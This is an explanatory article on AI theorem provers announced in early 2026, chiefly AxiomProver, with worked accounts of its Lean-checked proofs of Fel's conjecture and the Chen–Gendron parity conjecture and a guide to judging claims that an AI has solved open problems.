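# AxiomProver's four results of February 2026, compared with those of Google DeepMind's Aletheia and OpenAI's models

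## What Axiom, Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced in early 2026

AxiomProver is an AI system developed by Axiom Math, a start-up in Palo Alto, California. It takes a mathematical statement in ordinary language, searches for a proof, and writes the proof as code that a separate program can check step by step. In February 2026 Axiom published four results from the system and announced them as solutions to open problems, which are precise mathematical questions with no known proof or disproof in the literature. During the same weeks, Google DeepMind reported results from its research agent Aletheia, and OpenAI reported results from its own models.

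AI has since gone well beyond these results. In May 2026, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had solved the planar unit distance problem, which the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The early-2026 results are still useful for learning how to judge such announcements, because they are small enough to follow and the developers published much of the raw output. They also had problems. One solution turned out to be decades old, one computer check covered only part of the argument, and OpenAI later gave up a proof it had first believed.

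### The three developers

Carina Hong founded Axiom Math in 2025 after leaving a joint law and doctoral programme at Stanford. Its founding mathematician, Ken Ono, is a number theorist who took leave from an endowed chair at the University of Virginia. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Ono recalls wondering whether 20 more papers "that only people in my field will read" would help science more than joining the move to AI. Axiom said in March 2026 that it had raised $200 million at a valuation of $1.6 billion.

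Researchers give AxiomProver a problem in ordinary language. The system translates it into the programming language Lean and develops a proof there, while a checker verifies each step. Mathematicians then write a conventional paper based on the code. Ono told Axios that some open research problems took the system about 24 hours. It had already attempted the 2025 Putnam, a notoriously hard contest for undergraduates. *AxiomProver*, a page on the personal website wal.sh, reports that the system solved eight of the twelve problems by the deadline and all twelve some days later.

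*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia as an agent that works in prose and is built on Gemini Deep Think, a mode of Google's Gemini model that explores several ideas in parallel. A generator writes a candidate solution, and a verifier checks it for flaws. A reviser repairs small flaws, but a critical flaw sends the problem back to the generator. The loop ends when the verifier approves a solution or the attempts reach a preset limit. Aletheia can also search the web, which reduces the number of invented references. Because the verifier also relies on a language model, its approval filters out some errors but doesn't guarantee that a solution is correct. The verifier does allow Aletheia to return no answer, which *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes as a gain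 because researchers then spend less time on bad proofs.

OpenAI's purely mathematical results came from two models, both of which wrote their proofs in prose. One was GPT-5.2 Pro, the company's most capable model in January, which people outside OpenAI used on Erdős problems, the thousand-odd questions by Erdős that the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects in an online database. The other was an internal model still in training. OpenAI explained in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that a primary aim of this training was rigour, so that the model could think for many hours and stay confident in its conclusions.

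### Conjectures, proofs and Lean

A conjecture is a precise statement that is believed to be true but not yet proved. The belief often rests on examples, which can mislead. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 41 × 41, which is not prime. A proof covers all cases, using steps that each follow from axioms, definitions or earlier theorems.

Mathematicians mostly write proofs in prose and leave out steps that an expert can fill in, so an expert has to check them. This checking is a bottleneck, and AI has made it worse. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that language models easily generate candidate solutions, but few experts can judge them.

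Lean takes over part of the reading. It is a programming language built on dependent type theory, a logical system in which a statement is a kind of data type and a proof is an object of that type. To check a proof, the computer checks that the object has the right type. Writing mathematics in Lean is formalisation, and when an AI does it from ordinary text, the name is autoformalisation. *Reciprocals of Partition Polynomials* (2026), a later paper that used AxiomProver, gives the system exactly this double role of converting statements into Lean and then constructing the proofs. Here is a complete theorem in two lines:

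```
theorem double_is_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n + n) :=
  ⟨n, rfl⟩
```

The first line states that n + n is even for every natural number n, and the second line is the proof. Lean's library defines a number a as even when a = r + r for some r, so a proof has to supply an r and a reason why the equation holds. The proof above supplies n itself, and `rfl` (short for reflexivity) justifies the equation because both sides are the same expression. If the proof had supplied n + 1 instead, Lean would have rejected the file, because n + n and (n + 1) + (n + 1) are different numbers.

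Lean's kernel, a small program that accepts or rejects each step of a proof, makes the final decision on whether the proof is valid. As long as the kernel is sound, it will reject a false step wherever the proof came from, even if an AI arrived at it by guessing and wrote messy code. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes an example from mathematical physics. Gemini wrote a prose proof, Anthropic's Claude Code used it as the blueprint for about 10,000 lines of Lean, and the kernel checked the result, providing an assurance of correctness that neither model could give.

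The word `Even` in the example comes from Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and theorems already written in Lean. Without it, every project would have to start from the bare axioms. Its coverage determines which problems a system like AxiomProver can sensibly attempt. Axiom's *Proof of Concept* (2026) names the library's quality and breadth, ahead of the AI, as the usual limit on such work. Feng and colleagues at DeepMind see the limited coverage as a reason not to rely on Lean alone. They argue that only a tiny part of the research literature exists in Lean, so a system confined to it has far fewer tools than one that can cite any published theorem in prose.

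The kernel cannot check whether a definition matches what a mathematician meant. If someone defined "even" by a = r + s, where r and s can differ, every number would be even, and the kernel would accept a proof that 7 is even. People therefore still have to read the statement and its definitions and decide whether the Lean version is a faithful statement, meaning that it has the same meaning as the original mathematical claim.

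### The four AxiomProver results

Two of the four results settle published conjectures. *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (Chen, Cummins and colleagues, 2026) proves a formula that Leonid Fel had proposed. *Parity of k-differentials in genus zero and one* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a counting statement that Dawei Chen and Quentin Gendron had needed for theorems in an earlier geometry paper but could support only with numerical evidence. Dawei Chen, an author of both papers, brought the problem to Ono at the 2026 Joint Mathematics Meetings, a large annual conference.

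The other two results are less closely connected to earlier conjectures. In *Almost all primes are partially regular*, Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026) pose their own question, a weaker relative of an old conjecture of Kummer and Vandiver. In *Dead ends in square-free digit walks*, Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026) start from a conjecture of Steven J. Miller and others about square-free numbers, which no perfect square larger than 1 divides. It says that one can keep appending digits to some square-free number forever and keep it square-free. AxiomProver worked out how often this process is stuck at the first appended digit, but did not settle the conjecture.

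The Bernoulli numbers in the table are a sequence of fractions that appear in formulas for sums of powers. The density of a property is the limit, as X grows, of the share of whole numbers (or primes) up to X that have it. "Almost all" means a density of one.

| Result | Plain statement | Field | Preprint date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen–Gendron conjecture | For an odd number k and a suitable second number n, whether a certain count of pairs is odd or even depends on k alone | Number theory, with a use in the geometry of surfaces | February 2026 |
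| Fel's conjecture | Given coins of fixed values, one formula yields certain algebraic quantities from those values and the amounts the coins cannot make | Commutative algebra and additive number theory | 3 February 2026 |
| Partial regularity | Almost every prime p divides none of the numerators of the Bernoulli numbers B₂, B₄, B₆ and so on, up to an index somewhat below √p | Algebraic number theory | 3 February 2026 |
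| Dead ends | Square-free numbers that lose the property whichever digit one appends have a density of about 1.3 in a billion; a similar formula holds in every base | Elementary number theory | February 2026 |

AxiomProver formalised the main theorem in Lean for three of the four results. For the Chen–Gendron conjecture, it formalised one central identity, and the rest of the proof is in prose.

### January and February 2026 by date

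- 4 January: GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for a tightened version of Erdős problem 728, as The Decoder reported. Aristotle, a system from the start-up Harmonic, supplied the Lean proof. The author of the write-up, *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), calls it the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI solved autonomously.
- 19 January: Hüseynzadə (2026), in *Mathematicians confirm that GPT-5.2 Pro solves Erdös problem*, reported a proof of Erdős problem 281 that Neel Somani, a technology founder, had obtained from the same model. It later emerged that the literature already held a solution.
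- 29 January: DeepMind's team posted its study of 700 Erdős problems listed as open, which it had run through Aletheia in December 2025. Feng and colleagues addressed 13 of them, five with apparently new solutions and eight by locating earlier ones.
- 3 to 5 February: Axiom dated two of its preprints 3 February and published its post on Fel's conjecture two days later. Also on 5 February, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a test of ten research questions whose answers they had found but not published, as UNU's *Mathematicians Create New AI Math Test With Unpublished Problems* recounts.
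- 10 and 11 February: DeepMind described Aletheia in full. The main exhibit was a paper computing "eigenweights", constants from arithmetic geometry, whose mathematics Feng and colleagues credit entirely to the AI.
- 13 February: OpenAI published a physics result, which Anthropic (2026) covered in a monthly research round-up. GPT-5.2 proposed a formula for the scattering of gluons, the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and an internal OpenAI model proved it.
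- 14 February: OpenAI shared proof attempts for all ten First Proof questions. On 20 February OpenAI put at least five down as probably correct and withdrew its earlier confidence in a sixth.
- 24 February: Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, reported that Aletheia had solved six of the ten, by the majority view of the experts consulted.

*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) notes that the mathematicians behind First Proof did not grade the answers to this first batch. Both developers therefore scored their own answers, with advice from outside experts.

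### How the press told it

Wired broke the news of the four AxiomProver results on 4 February 2026 and described them as solutions to previously unsolved problems. Other outlets went further. In *Axiom.AI Just Solved a Math Problem No Human Could Crack*, published on the technology site eWeek, Harvey (2026) wrote that AxiomProver had gone from solving known problems faster to discovering something new. The headline refers to Fel's conjecture and overstates the result. Fel stated the conjecture in 2022, and nobody had published a proof by early 2026. Four years without a published proof is weak evidence that specialists had tried hard and failed, and no evidence that they could not have succeeded.

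Axiom was more careful, calling the work a case study in its post, "not a sweeping claim about automating research". The company said it had picked the problem partly because a Lean proof looked feasible. It also used the phrase "Zero human involvement" in the post, referring to the time after the run began. People had chosen the conjecture and written the definitions beforehand.

Of the four results, Fel's conjecture and the Chen–Gendron conjecture fit the description "previously unsolved" well. The description is generous for partial regularity, where Axiom posed the question itself. It was wrong for dead ends, because the mathematician Leon Mirsky had obtained that result in 1947. Chen and colleagues acknowledged this in an update after a colleague told them.

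News coverage also leaves out the failures. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, spoke in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". In a later test, users gave AxiomProver ten conjectures. *Reciprocals of Partition Polynomials* lists six that it formalised and proved without further mathematical help, plus a counterexample to part of a seventh. That is a strong result, and it is more informative than four successes reported without the number of attempts.

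### Five questions for a judge

The order matters here, since a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones pointless.

1. What exactly did the system prove? The statement in the paper or the Lean file may be narrower than the headline, or may differ from what the person who posed the problem had in mind.
2. Who or what checked the proof? A kernel, a second language model, a journal referee and the developer's own staff catch different errors.
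3. Was the result new? An "open" label in a database or a recent paper may only mean that nobody had found the older proof, and a solution that is already in print is a literature find.
4. How hard was the problem, and how much does the answer matter to mathematicians? Some open problems have resisted serious effort. Others had simply attracted little.
5. How much did people do? In an autonomous run they supply the input and then give no hints, corrections or added steps, but somebody still chose the problem, and somebody may have picked the best of several attempts.

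## From a written statement to a checked proof: Fel's conjecture

Fel's conjecture is the easiest of the four results to follow from start to finish. Axiom published AxiomProver's input and output files, and the proof uses only polynomials and power series, though the reader has to keep track of the subscripts.

### The input and output files

AxiomProver received three text files. `Fel_Conjecture.tex` states the conjecture and the definitions it depends on in ordinary mathematical language. `task.md` has a single line, "State and prove Fel's conjecture in Lean", and `.environment` specifies Lean version 4.26.0. The system produced `problem.lean`, which states the conjecture in Lean, and `solution.lean`, which contains the proof.

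To write the formal statement, according to Axiom, the system reused Mathlib's existing material on power series and algebra. For the proof, it generated lemmas (small theorems that serve as steps toward a larger one) about series expansions, products and coefficients, and combined them into a complete argument. Chen and colleagues wrote their paper without AI, and its proof is a streamlined account of the machine's. They also wrote a script, `examples.sage`, that computes worked examples and was never given to AxiomProver. The paper has since appeared in the *Journal of Combinatorial Theory, Series A*, which lists the project's five mathematicians as authors but not the engineers.

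Axiom has kept the same arrangement for later work. In *Reciprocals of Partition Polynomials*, each of six conjectures had its own statement file, a one-line task and a file naming the Lean version. From these files, an outsider can see exactly which definitions people supplied, but not whether earlier drafts of a statement file failed.

### What Axiom has disclosed about the design

Very little is public about how AxiomProver gets from input to output. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, the page that accompanies the contest solutions, describes the system as an "autonomous multi-agent ensemble theorem prover". "Multi-agent" generally means that several AI processes work on a task and exchange results, and an "ensemble" combines the output of several models or attempts. Axiom has not disclosed which language models it uses, how it trained them, how the agents divide up a proof or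 how the system decides to abandon an approach.

The contest page does give figures for each of the twelve problems. The shortest run took 43 minutes and the longest 518. Eleven runs used between 2 and 21 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and one used only 249,000. The finished proofs are 340 to 2,054 lines of Lean long and contain 11 to 78 theorems each.

Axiom hasn't published how much time or computing its proof of Fel's conjecture took. Ono mentioned 24 hours to Axios, but he was referring to unnamed problems, so outsiders can't work out either figure.

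### Coins, gaps and syzygies

With coins worth 3 and 5, you can pay exactly 0, 3, 5, 6, 8 and every larger whole amount. These amounts form a numerical semigroup, which is a set of non-negative whole numbers that contains 0, contains the sum of any two of its members, and leaves out only finitely many numbers. Any coins whose values are whole numbers with no common factor produce a numerical semigroup in the same way. The coin values d₁, …, dₘ are its generators, and m is the number of coins. The example above is written S = ⟨3, 5⟩.

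The gaps of S are the numbers it does not contain. For ⟨3, 5⟩ they are 1, 2, 4 and 7. The gap power sum Gᵣ is the sum of their r-th powers, so G₀ = 4 (the number of gaps), G₁ = 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 = 14 and G₂ = 1 + 4 + 16 + 49 = 70.

The Hilbert series of S stores the whole set in one expression. It is the sum of zˢ over all members s, which for ⟨3, 5⟩ begins 1 + z³ + z⁵ + z⁶ + z⁸. The variable z is only a placeholder, and the exponents carry the information. This infinite series always equals a fraction with a polynomial Q(z), the Hilbert numerator, on top:

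```
H(z) = Q(z) / ( (1 − z^d₁)(1 − z^d₂) ⋯ (1 − z^dₘ) )
```

For ⟨3, 5⟩, the numerator is 1 − z¹⁵. The fraction 1/((1 − z³)(1 − z⁵)) counts the ways to make each amount from 3s and 5s, and 15 is the smallest amount that can be made in two ways, as five 3s or three 5s. The term −z¹⁵ corrects for the double counting.

In algebra, the same coincidence can be written as an equation. If x = t³ and y = t⁵, then x⁵ = y³, because both sides equal t¹⁵. An equation like this is called a syzygy, and this one has degree 15. With more coins there are more equations, then relations between the equations, then relations between those relations. For ⟨4, 5, 6⟩, with x = t⁴, y = t⁵ and w = t⁶, the basic equations are y² = xw, of degree 10, and x³ = w², of degree 12, and there is one relation between them, of degree 22. The numerator is 1 − z¹⁰ − z¹² + z²². The equations contribute minus signs, the relations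 between them contribute plus signs, and the signs keep alternating with each further level of relations. Algebraists call the full hierarchy, with no redundant equations or relations, a minimal free resolution.

The conjecture comes from Fel (2020), *Genera of numerical semigroups and polynomial identities for degrees of syzygies*, published in a proceedings volume in 2022. Fel combines the syzygy degrees into alternating power sums Cₙ. Each Cₙ is the sum of the n-th powers of the degrees of the equations, minus the corresponding sum for the relations between them, plus the sum for the next layer of relations, and so on. For example, Cₙ = 15ⁿ for ⟨3, 5⟩ and Cₙ = 10ⁿ + 12ⁿ − 22ⁿ for ⟨4, 5, 6⟩.

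For n below m, these sums depend on the coins alone. From n = m onward the gaps enter as well. Fel divided out a known factor and gave the name Kₚ to what remained, for p = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

```
Kₚ = p! · Cₘ₊ₚ / ( (−1)ᵐ · d₁d₂⋯dₘ · (m + p)! )
```

With coins 3 and 5, this simplifies to Kₚ = 15ᵖ⁺¹ / ((p + 1)(p + 2)).

### The conjectured formula

Fel worked out Kₚ in terms of the gaps for p from 0 to 6, using the computer algebra program Mathematica for the last three, and found larger p too laborious. The coefficients in the seven formulas matched a family of polynomials Tₙ from an earlier study, Fel (2021).

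For two variables, the construction of the polynomials Tₙ starts from xⁿ + yⁿ − (x + y)ⁿ. This is zero whenever x or y is zero, so it has xy as a factor. Dividing by xy and by a suitable number leaves one of the polynomials. For example, n = 2 gives T₀ = 1, and n = 3 gives T₁ = (x + y)/2. For more variables, the starting expression includes the n-th powers of all sums of one or more of them, with alternating signs.

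It is convenient to write the Tₙ in terms of the power sums of the coin values, σₖ = d₁ᵏ + … + dₘᵏ:

```
T₀ = 1     T₁ = σ₁/2     T₂ = (3σ₁² + σ₂)/12     T₃ = σ₁(σ₁² + σ₂)/8
```

The conjecture also needs a second version, with δₖ = (σₖ − 1)/2ᵏ in place of each σₖ. Writing Tₙ(σ) and Tₙ(δ) for the two versions, Fel conjectured that for every p ≥ 0

```
Kₚ = Σ (r from 0 to p) binom(p, r) · Tₚ₋ᵣ(σ) · Gᵣ  +  2ᵖ⁺¹/(p + 1) · Tₚ₊₁(δ)
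```

where binom(p, r) is the number of ways to choose r things out of p. The left side comes from the syzygies, and the right side uses only the coin values and the amounts that the coins can't make. Fel also noted a consequence: if the formula holds for every p, every Kₚ is positive. Mathematicians disagree about how much the conjecture matters, but its meaning is precise enough to test with pencil and paper.

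For coins 3 and 5, σ₁ = 8 and σ₂ = 34, so δ₁ = 7/2 = 3.5 and δ₂ = 33/4 = 8.25.

- **p = 0.** The right side is G₀ + 2T₁(δ) = 4 + 3.5 = 7.5. The left side is 15/(1 × 2) = 7.5.
- **p = 1.** The right side is G₁ + T₁(σ)G₀ + 2T₂(δ). The terms are 14, then 4 × 4 = 16, then 2 × (3 × 12.25 + 8.25)/12 = 7.5, for a total of 37.5. The left side is 225/(2 × 3) = 37.5.

Chen and colleagues' largest example, ⟨5, 6, 8, 9⟩, has 17 syzygy degrees between 14 and 35. Adding and subtracting their fourth powers gives C₄ = 959,040, and dividing by 5 × 6 × 8 × 9 × 24 gives K₀ = 18.5. This takes a page of arithmetic, but the other side of the formula takes only a few seconds to work out. There are five gaps (1, 2, 3, 4 and 7), so it is 5 + 27/2, which is also 18.5.

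### The proof

The main idea is to replace z with eᵗ. Each zᵏ then becomes eᵏᵗ = 1 + kt + k²t²/2! + k³t³/3! + …, which contains every power of k. This turns a polynomial with certain numbers as exponents into a series with the power sums of those numbers as coefficients. A series written as a₀ + a₁t + a₂t²/2! + … is the exponential generating function of the sequence a₀, a₁, a₂, …, and the proof finds one for each quantity in the conjecture.

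1. **The gaps.** Let Φ(z) be the sum of z^g over all gaps g, which for ⟨3, 5⟩ is z + z² + z⁴ + z⁷. Then Φ(eᵗ) is the exponential generating function of G₀, G₁, G₂ and so on. For ⟨3, 5⟩ it begins 4 + 14t + 70t²/2!.

2. **The syzygies.** The polynomial 1 − Q(z) lists the syzygy degrees as exponents, with the same signs as in Cₙ. So 1 − Q(eᵗ) is the exponential generating function of C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on. For ⟨3, 5⟩ it is simply e¹⁵ᵗ.

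3. **The coins.** Let P(z) be the denominator of the Hilbert series, (1 − z^d₁)⋯(1 − z^dₘ), and let D be the product of the coin values. Define A(t) as the product of the factors (e^(dᵢt) − 1)/(dᵢt), one for each coin. Each factor 1 − e^(dᵢt) of P(eᵗ) equals −dᵢt times the matching factor of A(t), so

   ```
   P(eᵗ) = (−1)ᵐ · D · tᵐ · A(t)
   ```

Multiplying out A(t) produces the alternating sums that define the Tₙ, and A(t) is the exponential generating function of T₀(σ), T₁(σ) and so on.

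4. **The correction term.** Let B(t) = A(t) · t/(eᵗ − 1). This division removes the factor that a coin of value 1 would contribute, which lowers every σₖ by 1. The numbers δₖ are these lowered sums divided by 2ᵏ, so the coefficient of tⁿ in B(t) is 2ⁿ · Tₙ(δ)/n!. Dividing the equation in step 3 by 1 − eᵗ also gives

   ```
   P(eᵗ)/(1 − eᵗ) = −(−1)ᵐ · D · tᵐ⁻¹ · B(t)
   ```

5. **The link between them.** Every non-negative whole number is either in S or a gap, and the series for all of them is 1/(1 − z). Hence Q(z)/P(z) + Φ(z) = 1/(1 − z), which rearranges to Q = P/(1 − z) − P·Φ. Putting z = eᵗ and using steps 3 and 4,

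   ```
   1 − Q(eᵗ) = 1 + (−1)ᵐ · D · ( tᵐ⁻¹·B(t) + tᵐ·A(t)·Φ(eᵗ) )
   ```

6. **Comparing coefficients.** Two equal power series have equal coefficients. On the left, the coefficient of tᵐ⁺ᵖ is Cₘ₊ₚ/(m + p)!. On the right, it is (−1)ᵐ · D times the sum of two numbers: the coefficient of tᵖ⁺¹ in B(t), which is 2ᵖ⁺¹ · Tₚ₊₁(δ)/(p + 1)!, and the coefficient of tᵖ in A(t)·Φ(eᵗ), which is the sum of binom(p, r) · Tₚ₋ᵣ(σ) · Gᵣ divided by p!. Multiplying both sides by p! and dividing by (−1)ᵐ · D turns the left side into Kₚ and the right side into Fel's formula. ∎

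With coins 3 and 5 and p = 0, step 6 compares the coefficients of t². On the left, e¹⁵ᵗ contributes 225/2 = 112.5. On the right, D = 15, the coefficient of t in B(t) is 3.5, and the constant term of A(t)·Φ(eᵗ) is 4, which gives 15 × (3.5 + 4) = 112.5.

The proof never uses the fact that the sum of two members of a semigroup is also a member. The algebra works for any finite set of "gaps" and any coin values, provided that Q means the polynomial P/(1 − z) − P·Φ. The semigroup property is needed only to interpret the exponents of Q as syzygy degrees, and that interpretation is part of the definitions, which come before the proof.

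### Inspecting problem.lean

A person also has to check the definitions, because the kernel can't determine whether `problem.lean` states Fel's conjecture. The sensible check is to compare each definition with Fel's own paper, because Chen and colleagues rephrase several of them.

| Quantity | Fel's definition | Chen and colleagues' version | Why they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cᵣ | Alternating sum of r-th powers of syzygy degrees | Sum of nʳ times the coefficient of zⁿ in 1 − Q(z) | The numerator is the alternating sum over the resolution |
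| Kₚ | The factor left over in a formula for Cₘ₊ₚ | Cₘ₊ₚ divided by the known part | Rearrangement; the divisor is never zero |
| Tₙ(σ) | Quotient of an alternating sum of powers | n! times the coefficient of tⁿ in A(t) | Multiply out A(t) |
| Tₙ(δ) | Tₙ with δₖ in place of each power sum | n!/2ⁿ times the coefficient of tⁿ in B(t) | Remove a coin of value 1, then rescale |

The change to Cᵣ needs the most thought. Chen and colleagues read the syzygy sums off the numerator's coefficients, without mentioning a resolution, and concede that this is "somewhat ad hoc". Using a resolution would look faithful, but it would have required developing a theory of minimal resolutions for these rings in Lean, which Axiom had hoped to avoid when it chose the problem.

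The shortcut always gives the same Cᵣ as Fel's definition because, by a standard theorem of commutative algebra, Q is the alternating sum of z^(degree) over the whole resolution. If a degree occurs once among the equations and once among the relations between them, the two terms have opposite signs and cancel both in Q and in Fel's sum. With the shortcut as the definition, however, the kernel has checked an identity about coins, gaps and the coefficients of a polynomial, so a reader who wants a theorem about syzygies has to add the standard theorem.

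The library modules the proof needs are consistent with this reading. In *AxiomProver solves an open problem* (Nguyễn, 2026), a thread on the Lean community's chat server, Adam Topaz and Bryan Wang reduced the proof's Mathlib imports to four modules. None is about resolutions. One is about Bernoulli numbers, which makes sense because their exponential generating function is t/(eᵗ − 1), the extra factor in B(t). Topaz had earlier spent about an hour and a half on the code of a different AxiomProver paper before noticing the mix-up, so it helps to confirm first that the file belongs to the theorem.

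Number types deserve a look as well. Lean's natural numbers have their own division, which rounds down, so both of these lines are valid:

```
example : (7 : ℕ) / 2 = 3 := rfl
example : (7 : ℚ) / 2 = 3.5 := by norm_num
```

For coins 3 and 5, δ₁ is 7/2. A version written in ℕ (the natural numbers) would use 3 instead, so only a version in ℚ (the fractions) or a larger number system would state Fel's conjecture.

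Many slips of this kind make a statement false, so the search for a proof fails and somebody notices. Slips that make a statement too easy are more dangerous because the search can still succeed. A reader should check that the theorem covers every p and every number of coins, that it doesn't assume something no semigroup satisfies, and that Kₚ is defined independently of the formula. If the file defined Kₚ as the right side of the formula, the "conjecture" would be true by definition.

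Some differences are harmless because they make the theorem stronger. Fel assumes that no coin is redundant, and Chen and colleagues drop this assumption. Their theorem therefore covers every case in Fel's conjecture, as well as cases like ⟨3, 5, 8⟩, where the 8 is redundant.

The paper's prose contains two slips, even in the version revised after refereeing. Its first definition of Cᵣ has the wrong sign, which gives −15ʳ for ⟨3, 5⟩, but its worked example correctly has 15ʳ. The coefficient of G₁ in its formula for K₃ has a 12 in the denominator where Fel has a 4. Neither slip affects the proof, which uses the coefficients of the numerator with the right sign. If the sign error had reached the Lean statement, K₀ for ⟨3, 5⟩ would have been −7.5 on one side and 7.5 on the other, so no proof could have existed.

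A reader can catch this sort of mistake quickly with worked examples. At ⟨3, 5⟩, the Lean definitions should give K₀ = 7.5 and K₁ = 37.5. At ⟨4, 5, 6⟩, where the number of coins is odd and the syzygies have both signs, they should give K₀ = 11. Fel's formulas for K₀ to K₆, which predate AxiomProver, allow further tests.

Once the statement has passed, a computer can do the rest of the checking. Chen and colleagues supply a one-line command that runs comparator, a Lean tool that checks that the solution proves the theorem in `problem.lean` and not a slightly different one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, explains that AI-generated Lean code needs some tests before anyone can rely on it, and that Lean itself has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let a false theorem through. The post adds that for many of the papers OpenAI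 released in October 2026, nobody had yet run these tests systematically.

Axiom has since moved the Fel files from Lean 4.26.0 to 4.34.0-rc2, and the *FelConjecture* (2026) entry in Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, lists a September release that builds with the newer version. Because both versions accept the proof, it is less likely to depend on a bug in one of them. The Lean proof also covers the entire main theorem, so a reader who accepts the definitions and the textbook fact about resolutions doesn't have to trust any of the paper's prose.

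## How much of a proof the computer has checked: the Chen–Gendron conjecture

Lean's kernel checked the whole proof of Fel's conjecture, but only one of the two main lemmas in the proof of the Chen–Gendron conjecture. "Verified in Lean" could describe either result, so readers need to check which statements the Lean file contains. The Chen–Gendron proof is short enough to follow in full, so it is easy to see where the checked part ends.

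### The conjecture

Take an odd number k, at least 3, and a second whole number n. Neither n nor n + 1 may share a factor with k apart from 1. (Numbers with no shared factor are coprime.) Let m = (k − 1)/2. Then Nₖ(n) is the number of pairs of positive whole numbers (b₁, b₂) that meet three conditions:

- b₁ and b₂ are both at most m.
- b₁ + b₂ is at least m + 1.
- b₂ and n·b₁ leave the same remainder on division by k.

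In *Towards a classification of connected components of the strata of k-differentials* (2021), Chen and Gendron conjectured that Nₖ(n) has the same parity as ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋, meaning both are even or both are odd. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number.

For k = 5 and n = 2, m is 2. If b₁ = 1, then b₂ must be 2, and their sum, 3, is large enough. If b₁ = 2, then b₂ would have to be 4, which is too big. So N₅(2) = 1, and ⌊6/4⌋ is also 1.

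The count varies with n but keeps the same parity. For k = 19, Chen and Gendron found counts of 1, 3 and 5 for different values of n. These are all odd, as is ⌊20/4⌋ = 5. They settled the case n = 1 for every k and tested the other cases up to k = 21.

### Why geometers needed it

A Riemann surface is a surface with complex coordinates, such as a sphere (genus zero, no holes) or a doughnut (genus one, one hole). A k-differential on it is an expression that locally looks like f(z)(dz)ᵏ. Geometers fix the orders of its zeros and poles (where f vanishes or blows up) and study the space of all surfaces with such a k-differential, called a stratum. A stratum can have several disconnected pieces, which geometers tell apart by quantities that are constant on each piece. One is the spin parity, which is even or odd. *An algebro-geometric perspective on the topology of moduli spaces of differentials*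 (2026) recounts that in the classical case of k = 1 without poles, Kontsevich and Zorich needed only the spin parity and a two-fold symmetry to separate the pieces, of which there are at most three.

For larger odd k, the spin parity comes from a second surface that covers the first one k times. This cover can have many holes even when the original surface is a sphere, so the parity is hard to compute. Chen and Gendron showed that for a sphere with three zeros or poles, the parity in the main case depends only on whether Nₖ(n) is even or odd. They then used this result to derive the other cases in genus zero and one. Their final formulas therefore depended on the conjecture, and its proof made them unconditional.

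### The two lemmas

AxiomProver's proof works with a sum of rounded fractions:

```
Fₖ(a) = Σ (i from 1 to m) ⌊(a·i + m)/k⌋
```

In the numbering of Chen and colleagues, the proof consists of these two lemmas:

- **Lemma 2.5.** Nₖ(n) = Fₖ(n + 1) − Fₖ(n).
- **Lemma 2.4.** Let a be coprime to k. If a is odd, Fₖ(a) is even. If a is even, Fₖ(a) has the same parity as ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋.

The conjecture follows because one of n and n + 1 is odd and the other is even. Fₖ is even at the odd number, so the difference has the same parity as Fₖ at the even number, which is the parity of ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋. For k = 5 and n = 2, F₅(3) = ⌊5/5⌋ + ⌊8/5⌋ = 2 and F₅(2) = ⌊4/5⌋ + ⌊6/5⌋ = 1. The difference is 1, which matches the count.

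To prove Lemma 2.5, fix a value b for b₁ and let r be the remainder of n·b on division by k. The terms for i = b in the two sums differ by

```
⌊(r + m + b)/k⌋ − ⌊(r + m)/k⌋
```

Since r + m + b is below 2k, this difference is 0 or 1. It is 1 exactly when r + m is below k and r + m + b is at least k. Because k = 2m + 1, these conditions are equivalent to r ≤ m and b + r ≥ m + 1, which are the conditions for (b, r) to be one of the pairs in Nₖ(n). Adding up the differences for b = 1, …, m therefore counts the pairs.

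Lemma 2.4 uses Jacobi symbols. For an odd prime p that doesn't divide a, the Legendre symbol (a/p) is 1 if a leaves the same remainder as some square when divided by p, and −1 otherwise. Squares that aren't multiples of 5 leave remainder 1 or 4 when divided by 5, so (4/5) = 1 and (2/5) = −1. The Jacobi symbol (a/k) extends this to any odd k by multiplying the Legendre symbols for k's prime factors, including each repeated factor as many times as it occurs. For example, (2/15) = (2/3)(2/5) = (−1)(−1) = 1.

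Two classical lemmas compute the Jacobi symbol by counting:

- Eisenstein's lemma applies to odd a. It states that (a/k) = (−1)^S, where S is the sum of ⌊a·i/k⌋ for i from 1 to m.
- The Gauss–Schering lemma states that (a/k) = (−1)^U, where U is the number of i from 1 to m for which a·i leaves a remainder greater than m on division by k.

Adding m to a·i before dividing by k raises the rounded result by 1 exactly when the remainder is greater than m, so Fₖ(a) = S + U. If a is odd, S and U give the same Jacobi symbol, so they have the same parity and Fₖ(a) is even. If a is even, Eisenstein's lemma applies instead to a + k, which is odd and has the same Jacobi symbol as a. Replacing a by a + k increases S by 1 + 2 + … + m = (k² − 1)/8, so Fₖ(a) has the same parity as (k² − 1)/8. Checking the four possible remainders of k on division by 8 shows that ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋ also has this parity.

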